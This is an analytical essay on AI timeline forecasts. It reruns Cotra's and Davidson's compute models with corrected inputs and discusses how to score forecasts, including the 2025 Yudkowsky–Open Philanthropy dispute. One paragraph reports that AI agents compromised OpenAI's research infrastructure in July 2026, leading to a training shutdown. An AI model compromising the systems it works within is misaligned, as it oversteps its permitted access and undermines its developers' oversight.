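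In his companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. He thought that by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would be speeding up AI research by about 1.3x (a conservative guess) or 1.8x (a fairly aggressive one). Greenblatt's estimate for labour falls in that range, while the rest of the economy has hardly changed. Davidson therefore looks right about the order of events, but nobody has yet measured the effect on progress that the model requires.

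### Objections and Davidson's replies

One critic read the code and found that the model behaves oddly when the gap changes: making the hardest tasks harder to automate also makes the easiest ones easier. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks are 1,000 times harder to automate than Davidson thought, but leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP. The requirement for all tasks rises to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap to seven orders of magnitude. Because the code spaces the easier tasks according to the same gap, the requirement for 6% of tasks falls from 5 × 10³⁰ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier.

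Davidson replied that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20%, they are probably close together below it as well. That is a reasonable default, but it fits some futures poorly. Language models might be enough for the first fifth of tasks while the rest needed very expensive reinforcement learning, and learning more about that expense would not help estimate the difficulty of the first fifth. Davidson's code also doesn't match his full report. In the report, he expected the gap between 1% and 20% of tasks to be at least as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, but the code makes it about half as large. When the critic corrected this, the central date for AGI moved more than two years earlier.

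The critic also disputed Davidson's claim that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. In the model this happens because a wider gap lets weaker AI start helping with research sooner. But whatever slows takeoff might also slow research. A shortage of good training data, for example, could do both. When the critic widened the gap, tightened the bottlenecks and removed the option of longer thinking, the model gave both a slower takeoff and later AGI. Davidson's claim holds in his model when only the gap changes, but that doesn't establish it for the real world.

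One reader asked how the profit incentive would change as AI automated more tasks. Davidson replied that the model leaves out companies' incentives to invest. He accepted that this was a significant weakness, and in his summary he called the investment rules "hacky assumptions". He could imagine AI companies failing to capture enough of the value they create to pay for training runs much above $5 billion. Investors have been generous so far, but the model cannot represent a collapse in investment if revenue disappoints them.

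The model also assumes that people use AI as soon as it is good enough, and that workers move immediately to the tasks AI cannot do. Davidson thought delays would be short in AI research, which has no customers to reassure and faces little regulation. He lengthened his own estimates of takeoff by about 30% to allow for these delays and other practical difficulties. He expected much longer delays in the wider economy, where he thought that even with safe AI it would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%. OpenAI's researchers went from modest use of agents to daily use in about eight months, while American productivity growth has stayed ordinary, so he seems to have been right that AI research would adopt AI faster than the wider economy.

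Safety problems can still delay research inside a company. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. When it imposed further restrictions on Astra in August, the computation used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the displaced work moved to other models. That delay was short, and Davidson deliberately excluded any unusually large effort to slow down from his forecasts.

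### Looking for signs of takeoff

The table gives the simulations' median doubling times, in years, for the period before AI could do all cognitive tasks.

| | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 (at 3x a year) |
| World output | 21 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 23 (at 3% a year) |

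According to this table, algorithms are improving at the rate expected one to two years before full automation, and chips at the rate expected two to five years before, but the world economy is growing slightly more slowly than expected even ten years before. Adoption delays, which the model ignores, explain some of the mismatch in economic output. The figure for algorithms is misleading because Davidson, like Cotra, assumed much slower progress than Ho and colleagues found in data that end in 2023, before AI could have contributed much. A fast rate is therefore no sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development. It would be much better evidence if the rate kept rising while the number of researchers and the supply of computation grew as before.

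Davidson's forecast of how long takeoff will last cannot be tested until AI can clearly automate more than 20% of tasks readily. Even afterwards, the date it passed 20% may be hard to agree on, because nobody measures that share. The forecast will also be difficult to refute because it covers such a wide range. Davidson gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of less than about three months and a 20% chance to one of more than ten years. If AI passed 20% in 2027, a takeoff that ended that year and one still under way in 2037 would both be within the range he thought plausible.

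## What the models predict when their inputs are corrected

In 2025 John Crox, whose comparison of growth rates appears in Astral Codex Ten, reran Davidson's model with measured inputs. He started from the interactive model's central settings, which predict full automation of the economy in about 2040, three years before the median of Davidson's simulations. He changed two inputs, how fast effective compute grows and how much of it full automation requires.

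### From 2040 to 2028

Crox took his growth rates from Epoch AI, which estimated that training compute was growing 4–5x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3x, or roughly 12x a year combined. To match these rates, he raised growth in the share of the world's chips used for the largest run from 55% to 150% a year, and growth in research effort on algorithms from 18% to 140%. He kept Davidson's value of 1.25 for returns to research. These changes, with a smaller one to chip research, moved the model's predicted date for full automation to late 2034.

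The time needed to cross a gap depends on orders of magnitude per year, which rise from 0.40 to 1.08, a factor of 2.7. Crox describes the new rate as five times faster, which is true of the yearly multiples.

The model also limits the effect by capping the largest run at 10% of the world's chips. With Davidson's settings, the run reaches that cap around 2029, after which its physical compute grows only about 25% a year, apart from slow gains in chip efficiency. With growth of 150% a year, it would reach the cap by about 2025. Most of the later acceleration in Crox's version must therefore come from algorithms.

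For the requirement, Crox worked backwards from what AI could already do. He judged that companies could use the best models of late 2024 to automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he estimated that those models had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, counted from the algorithms of 2022. Davidson's central estimates put two orders of magnitude between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do 20%, and four more between 20% and 100%. AI at 2.5% has covered a little over half an order of magnitude of that distance and has about 5.3 to go:

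10²⁷ × 10⁵·³ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP.

Davidson had assumed 10³⁶, which is 5,000 times more.

| | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement alone moves the date by eight years, and the faster growth by five or six. With only Epoch's numbers put in, the model gives late 2034. Crox got 2030 by also applying his own judgment about the systems of 2024, which Alexander leaves out when he writes that Crox got that date by putting Epoch's numbers into the model.

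The 2030 figure is an average of three scenarios. The central one puts full automation in 2027 or 2028. It assumes that growth in training compute slows from 4x to 2.5x a year, because keeping up the old pace would cost each company hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030. The aggressive scenario starts from 10% of research tasks, narrows the gap and assumes no slowdown, which gives 2026. The conservative one starts from 1%, widens the gap and gives 2035. Crox calculated these dates in a spreadsheet that leaves out AI's help with research until about the final year, so the dates use much less of Davidson's model than the four in the table do.

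### 2.5x or 3.6x a year

Crox and Alexander disagree about the growth rate of effective compute in the old models. Crox gives 2.5x a year for Davidson's, and Alexander gives 3.6x for both Davidson's and Cotra's.

In Davidson's settings, as Crox lists them, the share of world output spent on chips grows 19% a year, the share of chips used for the largest run grows 55%, and world output grows 3%. Spending on the largest run therefore grows 1.19 × 1.55 × 1.03 ≈ 1.9x a year. Research effort grows about 19% a year, including population growth, so algorithms improve by 1.19¹·²⁵ ≈ 1.24x. Together, spending and algorithms give 2.4x a year before any improvement in chips. If cumulative chip research grows 4% a year and each doubling of it doubles FLOP per dollar five times, better chips multiply this by 1.22, for a total of 2.9x.

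Cotra's long-run rates multiply to 2.5x a year. She forecast growth of about 7x a year from 2020 to 2025 because she expected a spending boom. Her path averages 3.6x a year from 2020 to about 2034, but Alexander presents 3.6x as a steady yearly rate. He also gives 3.6x as the measured growth in physical compute, so he may have repeated the wrong figure. Crox's 2.5x describes both models better.

### Which input moved the date most

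In early 2026, Alexander wrote that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but that her estimate of algorithmic progress ruined the forecast. He thinks correcting that one input would have brought her forecast very close to the dates forecasters give today.

By her arithmetic, a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms is met in about 2046. The table shows how that date shifts when one input at a time is changed to a value close to what has been measured since.

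| Change to Cotra's inputs | Crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 2046 |
| Chips: 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025, then 1.4x a year | 2043 |
| Spending: $500 million in 2025, then doubling every year | 2046 |
| Algorithms: 2.1x a year from 2020 | 2036 |
| Algorithms: 3x a year from 2020 | 2033 |
| Requirement: 100 times lower | 2040 |
| Chips, spending and algorithms (3x) together | 2031 |

Alexander is right about which growth rate mattered most. Faster spending growth doesn't change the result here, because spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP before developers meet the requirement either way. It would matter more if the requirement were low enough for developers to meet before spending reached that ceiling.

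But Cotra would also have had to drop her caps on the total gain from algorithms. At 3x a year, algorithmic gains reach the smallest cap, one order of magnitude, in about two years and the largest, five orders of magnitude, by 2030. The largest cap delays the crossing from 2033 to 2037, and a tighter cap would delay it further.

### Reruns without hindsight

At least two people changed Cotra's inputs years before Crox and got much earlier dates. Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, has since recalled in a discussion with Yudkowsky that he went through her spreadsheet at the time, changed each parameter to what he thought was more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. His comments from the time at least support the direction of his changes, since he argued that Cotra's distribution of requirements should be substantially lower and might fall faster than she projected.

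Hobbhahn published his inputs in 2022. His best guess put the median at 2036, with a 10% chance by about 2025.

| Input | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn's best guess (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time for compute needed, through better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Doubling time for FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Model's computation compared with a brain's | 10 times | About a third |
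| Weight on lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% |
| Weight on genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 |

His rate of algorithmic progress works out to 1.5–1.7x a year, faster than Cotra's but well below most later estimates for language models. He expected chips to improve more slowly than she did, so much of the change came from his assumption that a smaller model would be enough and from the greater weight he gave the low anchors. His personal median, which allowed for wars, pandemics and other things outside his forecasting model, was later, about 2041. By December 2023 he had moved it to 2030 or earlier.

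Hobbhahn wanted the growth rates to be distributions that could change over time instead of single values, and this objection was probably more useful than his median. If Cotra had allowed anything from 1.3x to 3x for algorithms, the crossing in the example would have ranged from 2046 to 2033 with the same requirement. Alexander adds that a formal sensitivity analysis would then have shown that algorithmic progress was an input that deserved more work.

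### Crox's predictions for 2025 and 2026

Crox described what he expected by the end of each year in his central scenario, so part of his revision can already be checked.

He predicted 2025 well. He expected the leading companies' revenue to grow 3–10x, and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 5x or 7x, depending on which starting figure is right. He thought Anthropic would probably reach level 3 on its own safety scale, which covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and it did, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). He also expected early agents to start working. Coding agents spread quickly that year, while general-purpose ones struggled to find users. The prediction that mattered most for his date was that AI could automate 10% of AI research, but nobody measured whether it could.

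He predicted at least 20% for the end of 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposed tracking the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of that work.

The result for GPT-6 Astra is similar. If it took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train and algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2022, its effective compute is around 10²⁹ FLOP. On Crox's revised scale, AI needs 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to automate 20% of tasks, so Astra should be able to automate about 30%. On Davidson's original scale, Astra falls short of the compute needed for even the easiest tasks. The comparison is loose, because leading a piece of work differs from being able to automate it and the two figures come from different companies.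 Still, it is evidence that Davidson's requirement was too high.

Crox expected society to start taking AGI seriously in 2026 and investment to surge. The investment, at least, has come. He also expected mass layoffs in certain industries but gave no number, so that prediction is hard to score. His aggressive scenario, in which every task is automated by the end of this year, clearly will not happen.

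He may have underestimated how much AI would speed up research. In his central scenario, AI's help barely changes the overall pace of progress in 2026 and 2027. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as before. METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing and staffing records, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 staff. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

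In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own work. Crox's prediction has probably failed at one company but may still hold at others.

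### Why a plausible date is weak confirmation

Alexander notes that the revised date of 2030 matches current opinion. This is a weak test of the model, because current opinion is itself a forecast, and the people who hold it have often used these same models. Kokotajlo used to tell anyone who asked about timelines to start with Cotra's framework. If AI stalls in 2028, the revised model and current opinion will both be wrong.

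The 2.5% is also a judgment, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data. He relied on surveys of researchers and on a METR test in which late-2024 models matched people who had worked on research engineering problems for about four hours. As a sanity check, he considered what researchers might pay for AI tools. One percent of a $500,000 salary is about $400 a month, and he thought they would probably pay more than that.

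The exact percentage matters less when effective compute grows quickly. Starting from 1% instead of 10% raises the requirement about 30-fold, which delays the date by only 16 months if effective compute grows 12x a year, but by nearly four years at Davidson's 2.5x.

A more serious problem is that Crox measured AI's share of AI research and used it to set a requirement for the whole economy. Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than other work, and Crox accepts that it would be automated a year or two earlier. A model that can do 2.5% of AI research may be able to do much less than 2.5% of other work, in which case the requirement for full automation would be higher than 2 × 10³².

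Another weakness is that Crox's central scenario has companies training the models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion, and he later agreed that they would very probably cost more. He suggested that a single training run might need only about 5% of a company's computing budget, as GPT-4.5 did, in which case the compute figures could still hold. But he conceded that he could then no longer use the model to show that companies could afford the whole effort.

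Yudkowsky argued to Kokotajlo that if the same framework can produce 2030 or 2050, its users should admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working through the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Both are partly right. The growth rates in Crox's revision come from measurements that anyone can dispute, and they moved the date by more than five years without relying on intuitions about AGI, but the move from 2034 to 2028 has much weaker support.

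### The models that came next

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps the idea of effective compute but no longer uses the brain to estimate how much compute AI needs. The group thought trends in AI capabilities had become better evidence.

| Part of the model | Cotra | Davidson | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the requirement | Brains, genomes and evolution | Cotra's distribution, raised tenfold | Trend in the METR time horizon, later also coding speed and revenue |
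| AI's help with algorithms | None | Share of research tasks automated | Coding and "research taste" |
| AI's help with chips and the economy | None | Included | Left out |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The group modelled it separately because automated coding soon stops helping if there is too little computing power to run more experiments.

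The group's first version put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, mostly because the group fixed problems in the model. In the five-year comparison, about two years came from reducing the effect of early AI help, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns to research and contained a bug. Another year came from counting computing power for experiments, one from slower growth in computing and staff, and about one from updated parameters. The group says that Davidson's model with updated inputs gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

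The choice of trend affects the forecast as much as the biological anchors once did. With Kokotajlo's settings, each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Switching to a plain exponential delays the predicted automation of coding from 2029 to 2034. If he also uses the faster doubling time seen recently, the predicted date is 2030.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added coding speed and revenue as alternatives to time horizon for estimating the requirement, partly because nobody knew what time horizon would count as full automation of coding. The three methods gave similar dates, though each relied on the forecasters' own guesses. The group also questioned the foundation of all these models, calling the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

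The forecasts had to change again within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the simulations that reached 1.7x, and the median date for AI able to replace the best human AI researchers became February 2027. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of just 1.2x in May, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Like Crox, they fitted an older model to an uncertain estimate of what AI is doing now. If they had used 1.1x, the low end of METR's range, their dates would hardly have moved.

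## How to score these forecasts before their dates have passed

Cotra forecast spending, the price of computation and algorithmic efficiency year by year, so readers can already compare those forecasts with the record. It is too early to check her forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive and how much compute it will take to train. The compute requirement will stay unknown until someone trains such a model.

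The errors in her inputs are easiest to compare as shifts in the date of the crossing. Her long-run rates imply that effective compute grows 2.5x a year, so each order of magnitude takes two and a half years. Her forecast for the largest run of 2025 was off by about 25%, which moves the date by three months. Her forecast for algorithms has a larger error, which is still growing. By 2026 it was 16 times too low if the true gain was 2.1x a year, which moves the date by three years, or 140 times too low if the gain was 3x, which moves it by more than five.

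These figures measure how far off Cotra's forecasts were, but they are not strictly scores. She gave each input a single path with no range around it, so nobody can tell how large a miss should have surprised her. She did give probabilities for the date, and those can be scored properly eventually.

### A worked example

The logarithmic score is a standard way to grade probabilities. A forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened scores log₂ p, in units called bits. Certainty in the right answer scores 0, a coin-flip scores −1, and someone who called the outcome impossible scores minus infinity. The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q, the score to expect is

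p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − q),

which is highest when q equals p.

Cotra's 2020 model put the probability of transformative AI by 2031 at about 9% (its headline figure of 10% falls between its values for 2031 and 2032). Suppose a rival forecast had been 50%.

| | Chance by 2031 | Score if it arrives | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | 9% | −3.5 | −0.1 |
| Rival | 50% | −1 | −1 |
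| Ratio of the probabilities | | 5.5 to 1 for the rival | 1.8 to 1 for the model |

Someone who initially thought the model and its rival equally likely to be right would give the rival an 85% chance after an arrival, or the model a 64% chance after a non-arrival, so neither result would settle which is right.

The years so far provide much less evidence. The model's probability of transformative AI was 5.2% by 2028 and 7.7% by 2030, and extending that curve backwards gives about 4% by the end of 2026. A rival forecaster who spread the 50% evenly over the ten years to the end of 2030 would have given 30% by that date. The absence of transformative AI favours the model over that forecast by 0.96 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. If the rival had put most of the chance in the last four years and given only 10% by now, the ratio would be below 1.1 to 1. Someone who trusted the two forecasts equally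 at the start should now give the model between 52% and 58%, depending on which rival forecast they compare it with.

### Judging a forecast by later forecasts

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the report's conclusion twenty years too late, comparing its median of 2052 with what people expect now. Such a verdict depends on the judge's own forecast and may be wrong if that forecast is wrong. In the example above, a judge who now sees a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2031 will expect the rival to finish 0.8 bits ahead, while a judge who sees a 10% chance will expect the model to finish 0.5 bits ahead. A judge who sees a 26% chance will expect a tie.

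In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter called titotal writes that nobody knows whether the old probabilities for AGI or for catastrophe were bad, because neither event has happened.

That goes a little too far. Today's forecasters have six years of data that Cotra lacked, some of which directly contradicts her inputs. Sound forecasters also shouldn't be able to predict which way their own forecasts will move, so a median that moves from 2050 to the early 2030s suggests that something was wrong with the original forecast. But opinion can also swing back. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again, so at least one of those moves was away from the truth.

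### Deciding what counts as a hit

Counting how many inputs a forecaster got right is misleading because it ignores whether the errors share a direction. If someone multiplies four inputs and gets each wrong by a factor of two, errors in random directions partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about four. If the errors are all in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 16. Alexander blames Cotra's date on one large error and a few smaller ones that "all shared the same direction". That is mostly right. Her price for computation, her rate of algorithmic progress and her omission of AI's help with research all made the date later, but her spending guesses for 2020 and 2021 were too high, which is an error in the other direction. Errors can also be shared across reports. Cotra and Davidson assumed nearly the same rate of algorithmic progress, so their two misses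 on that input amount to roughly one.

Between 2020 and 2022, the milestone Cotra had in mind changed from AI that automates most remote work to AI that automates AI research. Matthew Barnett, who expects AI later than most people in this debate, holds her to the original definition. In a passage he quotes, the 2020 report says that the world economy would more than double within four years of transformative AI. He still finds a median of about 2050 reasonable by that standard, and his own is about 2045. In the same world, someone else could watch AI replace the best AI researchers in 2028 and conclude that Cotra's forecast was more than twenty years too late. The fair test is the definition she published, even though slow adoption could hide the growth for some years.

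**Deliberate slowdowns.** Her dates assume that nobody stops or slows the work on purpose. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. One such wait a year for five years would add 10 to 15 months, which would matter far more for a median of 2028 than for one of 2052.

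If governments slow AI development, it would make sense to score the forecasts' inputs up to the day the slowdown begins and leave only the date unscored. Scorers usually cancel a conditional forecast when its condition fails, but doing so here would bias the record. Governments are most likely to step in if AI is advancing quickly, so cancelling would remove the cases in which forecasts of long timelines were about to be proved wrong.

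Strictly speaking, Cotra's model forecasts when somebody could afford the training run for transformative AI, not when somebody will carry it out. If a company trains transformative AI in 2031, the run was affordable by then, and the model was too pessimistic about affordability. If nobody has trained it by 2060, a defender of the model can still say that the run was affordable but the data or ideas were missing. The arrival date can therefore show that the model's forecast was too late much more easily than it can show that it was too early. Cotra also used her curve as a rough forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, and scoring it as an arrival forecast rules out that defense.

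When Ajeya Cotra released her draft, she wrote that she had spent most of her effort on the framework's structure and that many inputs were not "pinned down well". Her model gave an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and she gave 15%, so the choice between them changes her score by only about a quarter of a bit if it arrives by then. The choice of forecast matters more when scoring Open Philanthropy as a whole. Davidson's priors gave 8% for AGI by the same year and his takeoff model had a median of 2043, so a critic or a defender can choose which report to grade.

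Some forecasts were never published, and nobody can give the forecasters credit for being right without proof of what they predicted. One commenter recalls a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously. They feared that saying so publicly would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. Another commenter wished that people in that position would publish a hash, a short code computed from a text, so that they could later prove what they had written without revealing it now.

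### The dispute of December 2025

Yudkowsky started the argument with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believed that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had bad timelines, had reached them by invalid reasoning, and had used them to direct funding at the expense of saner views. He asked for evidence that anyone who expected AI in less than 30 years, or put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT. He would not count being allowed to disagree at meetings as evidence.

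He also did not accept the 10% chance by 2036 as a defence. He compared it to an expensively dressed expert on a sinking ship telling passengers on their way to the lifeboats that the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week.

Yudkowsky thinks Cotra would have done better to say "I don't know". He says he told her that neither of them knew, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late.

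He looks right about the direction. The error was also partly foreseeable, since Cotra's main source on algorithms contained faster rates than the one she used, and Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn got much earlier medians by changing her inputs. But "I don't know" can't be scored, and turning it into numbers would not have helped. Davidson's priors, which left out the state of the field, came close to doing that, and they gave less than half of Cotra's probability for 2036. Her argument was elaborate and partly mistaken, but it still moved her towards earlier dates than professed ignorance did. If both milestones arrive by 2036, her model will beat his priors by more than 2 to 1.

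Yudkowsky has never published a probability distribution, so his critics work from a bet and a remark. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that AGI would not come just from scaling up ChatGPT, that it would take surprisingly long, and that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. One commenter read this as a median of late 2028. The commenter guessed that Cotra's forecast of 2050 corresponded to about 2056 for AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself. He concluded that Yudkowsky would come out ahead if such AI arrived before 2037 and Cotra if it came later, and he put the chance of it arriving before 2037 at 55%.

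The year 2037 is a sensible dividing line if one measures errors as ratios, because it is 17 years after 2020, about twice the 8 years to 2028 and half the 36 years to 2056. The comparison is still generous to Yudkowsky, because he made the kindergarten remark more than two years after Cotra's draft, and by then she had already moved to 2040. The bet is older than her report, but he did not mean it entirely seriously. It also concerns extinction, so if humanity survives to 2030, Yudkowsky will lose to Caplan, but that won't show that Cotra's forecast was more accurate.

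His older forecasts count against him too. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that at each stage of his career he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology, and did not obviously learn from the ones that failed. If someone has predicted imminent upheaval for decades, one success is weaker evidence of good judgment.

The mathematics olympiad is the only clear result that separates the two camps. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold in 2025 at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so he scores at least one bit more, about the same as for calling a coin toss correctly.

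Defenders of Open Philanthropy pointed out that the superforecasters had done far worse, above all on the cost of training runs. Yudkowsky suspected that forecasters could sense which kind of disagreement the funder wanted to hear. He cited a contest for criticism of its views in which, he said, all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. A commenter replied that forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy should have moved towards its numbers, but they expected much slower progress than its staff did. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying he should now think somewhat less of superforecasters on AI. The simpler explanation, that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress in the 2020s, fits the evidence better than Yudkowsky's.

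One researcher with some inside knowledge agreed that, if the organisation had to be assigned beliefs in 2020, a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin would be roughly right. People disagree about whether those beliefs directed the money. Another commenter said that most of the AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk, because many staff thought they could do more good there. Someone who had worked on Davidson's takeoff report said that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release, although Open Philanthropy published it afterwards.

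The researcher also recalled working at a group that Open Philanthropy funded and asking an Open Philanthropy employee for an opinion. The employee refused to give one, so that grantees would not adopt the funder's views.

Nobody in the exchange produced a breakdown of grants, so most of this dispute rests on what each side remembers. The best written evidence favours the defenders. Karnofsky said in 2016 that he would not give AI risk such high priority if he thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was 10% or less. Yudkowsky answered that money given "just in case" tends to fund papers that do more harm than good. That may be true, but no scoring rule for dates can test a complaint about grants.

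Karnofsky replied that making good predictions and making good decisions are separate skills. A trader, for example, can decide whether to buy a share and how to hedge without working out the full range of future prices. He said he spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He thinks following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, since many of them wanted more money for technical research and less effort on policy.

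He has a point about decisions, but his trader would still lose money by misjudging the chance of a crash badly enough. A funder who believes an outcome is 15% likely and one who believes it is 50% likely might both act, but they would probably spend at different speeds.

### Bounds on the date

In 2021 Karnofsky explained how he thought people should use Cotra's report. Unlike a climate model, which estimates each major factor and combines them into a best guess of the temperature, Cotra's model left out factors that were almost certain to matter, so he did not think it could pinpoint a year. He used it to set bounds on the date, and said which probabilities he could sympathise with.

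| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 to 90% |

The logarithmic score gives a 50% forecast −1 whatever happens, so the middle row can't count for or against him. He started from "mild surprise" if transformative AI had not arrived by then, which he would translate as 60–65% on most topics, but lowered it to 50% because he felt that such a large claim carried a burden of proof.

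The range in the 2036 row has fared worst. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky said he now puts the chance by 2036 above 50%, which is outside the range he could sympathise with in 2021. He puts it above 50% even by about 2031. He has seen four more years of evidence, so this alone does not make the old range unreasonable. But Kokotajlo's estimate was already outside that range at the time, and Karnofsky now thinks Kokotajlo was "more correct in that exchange".

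The argument's weakness was visible in 2021. The cost of a brute-force route can limit how late transformative AI is likely to arrive, but not how early, so Karnofsky needed other reasons for his ceiling of 50% by 2036. He thought that learning long tasks might need more computation than anyone could buy, that fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right data and training environments, and that nothing suggested a wholly new method would appear in time. He also set the ceiling without including the effect of AI profits on investment, which he knew could make the date earlier.

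Little that has happened since 2021 suggests that 2060, his bound on the late side, is too early, and his "at least 10%" by 2036 now looks very safe. The report gave good reason to take the possibility seriously, which was his stated purpose, but not to doubt people with shorter timelines.

### Other forecasts from the period

The table applies the logarithmic score to a single year, 2036, for several forecasts of the time. Each row has its own milestone. The 2017 figures come from an exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the philosopher Toby Ord described in his reply to Yudkowsky.

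| Forecast | Milestone | Chance by 2036 | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford exercise, 2017 | AGI | Just over 50% | About −1 | About −1 |
| Cotra's model, 2020 | Transformative AI is affordable | 18% | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Davidson's priors, 2021 | AGI | 8% | −3.6 | −0.1 |
| Metaculus, 2021 | First AGI | Just under 50% | About −1 | About −1 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 35% | −1.5 | −0.6 |

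Eight people in the Oxford exercise gave forecasts for AGI without seeing each other's answers, and their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord thinks these have held up well, though he too is comparing them with current opinion. The person who said 2024 gave about a 50% chance that AGI would not arrive by then, roughly half the probability given by anyone who thought its arrival by then very unlikely. The philosopher William MacAskill remembers that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast, which again makes the report a poor summary of what its readers believed.

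Metaculus was also well ahead of Cotra in 2021. One commenter suggests that its users include unusually many people who work in AI or worry about it. This may be why they beat the superforecasters, but it also means their forecasts were not independent of the debate around her report.

Expert surveys are harder to compare with these forecasts. Respondents to a 2014 survey gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, which is a decade earlier than Cotra's median. In the 2017 survey that Carlsmith used, answers varied so much with the wording that almost any forecast matches the answers to some version of the question. Comparisons therefore need to use the same version throughout.

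*AI Timelines*, a discussion from late 2023, includes forecasts from Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI for when AI would be able to automate 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, although each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. If error is measured as the ratio between the predicted and actual wait, Kokotajlo will be closest if AI reaches that point before early 2031, Cotra if it does so between then and about 2046, and Erdil if it takes longer.
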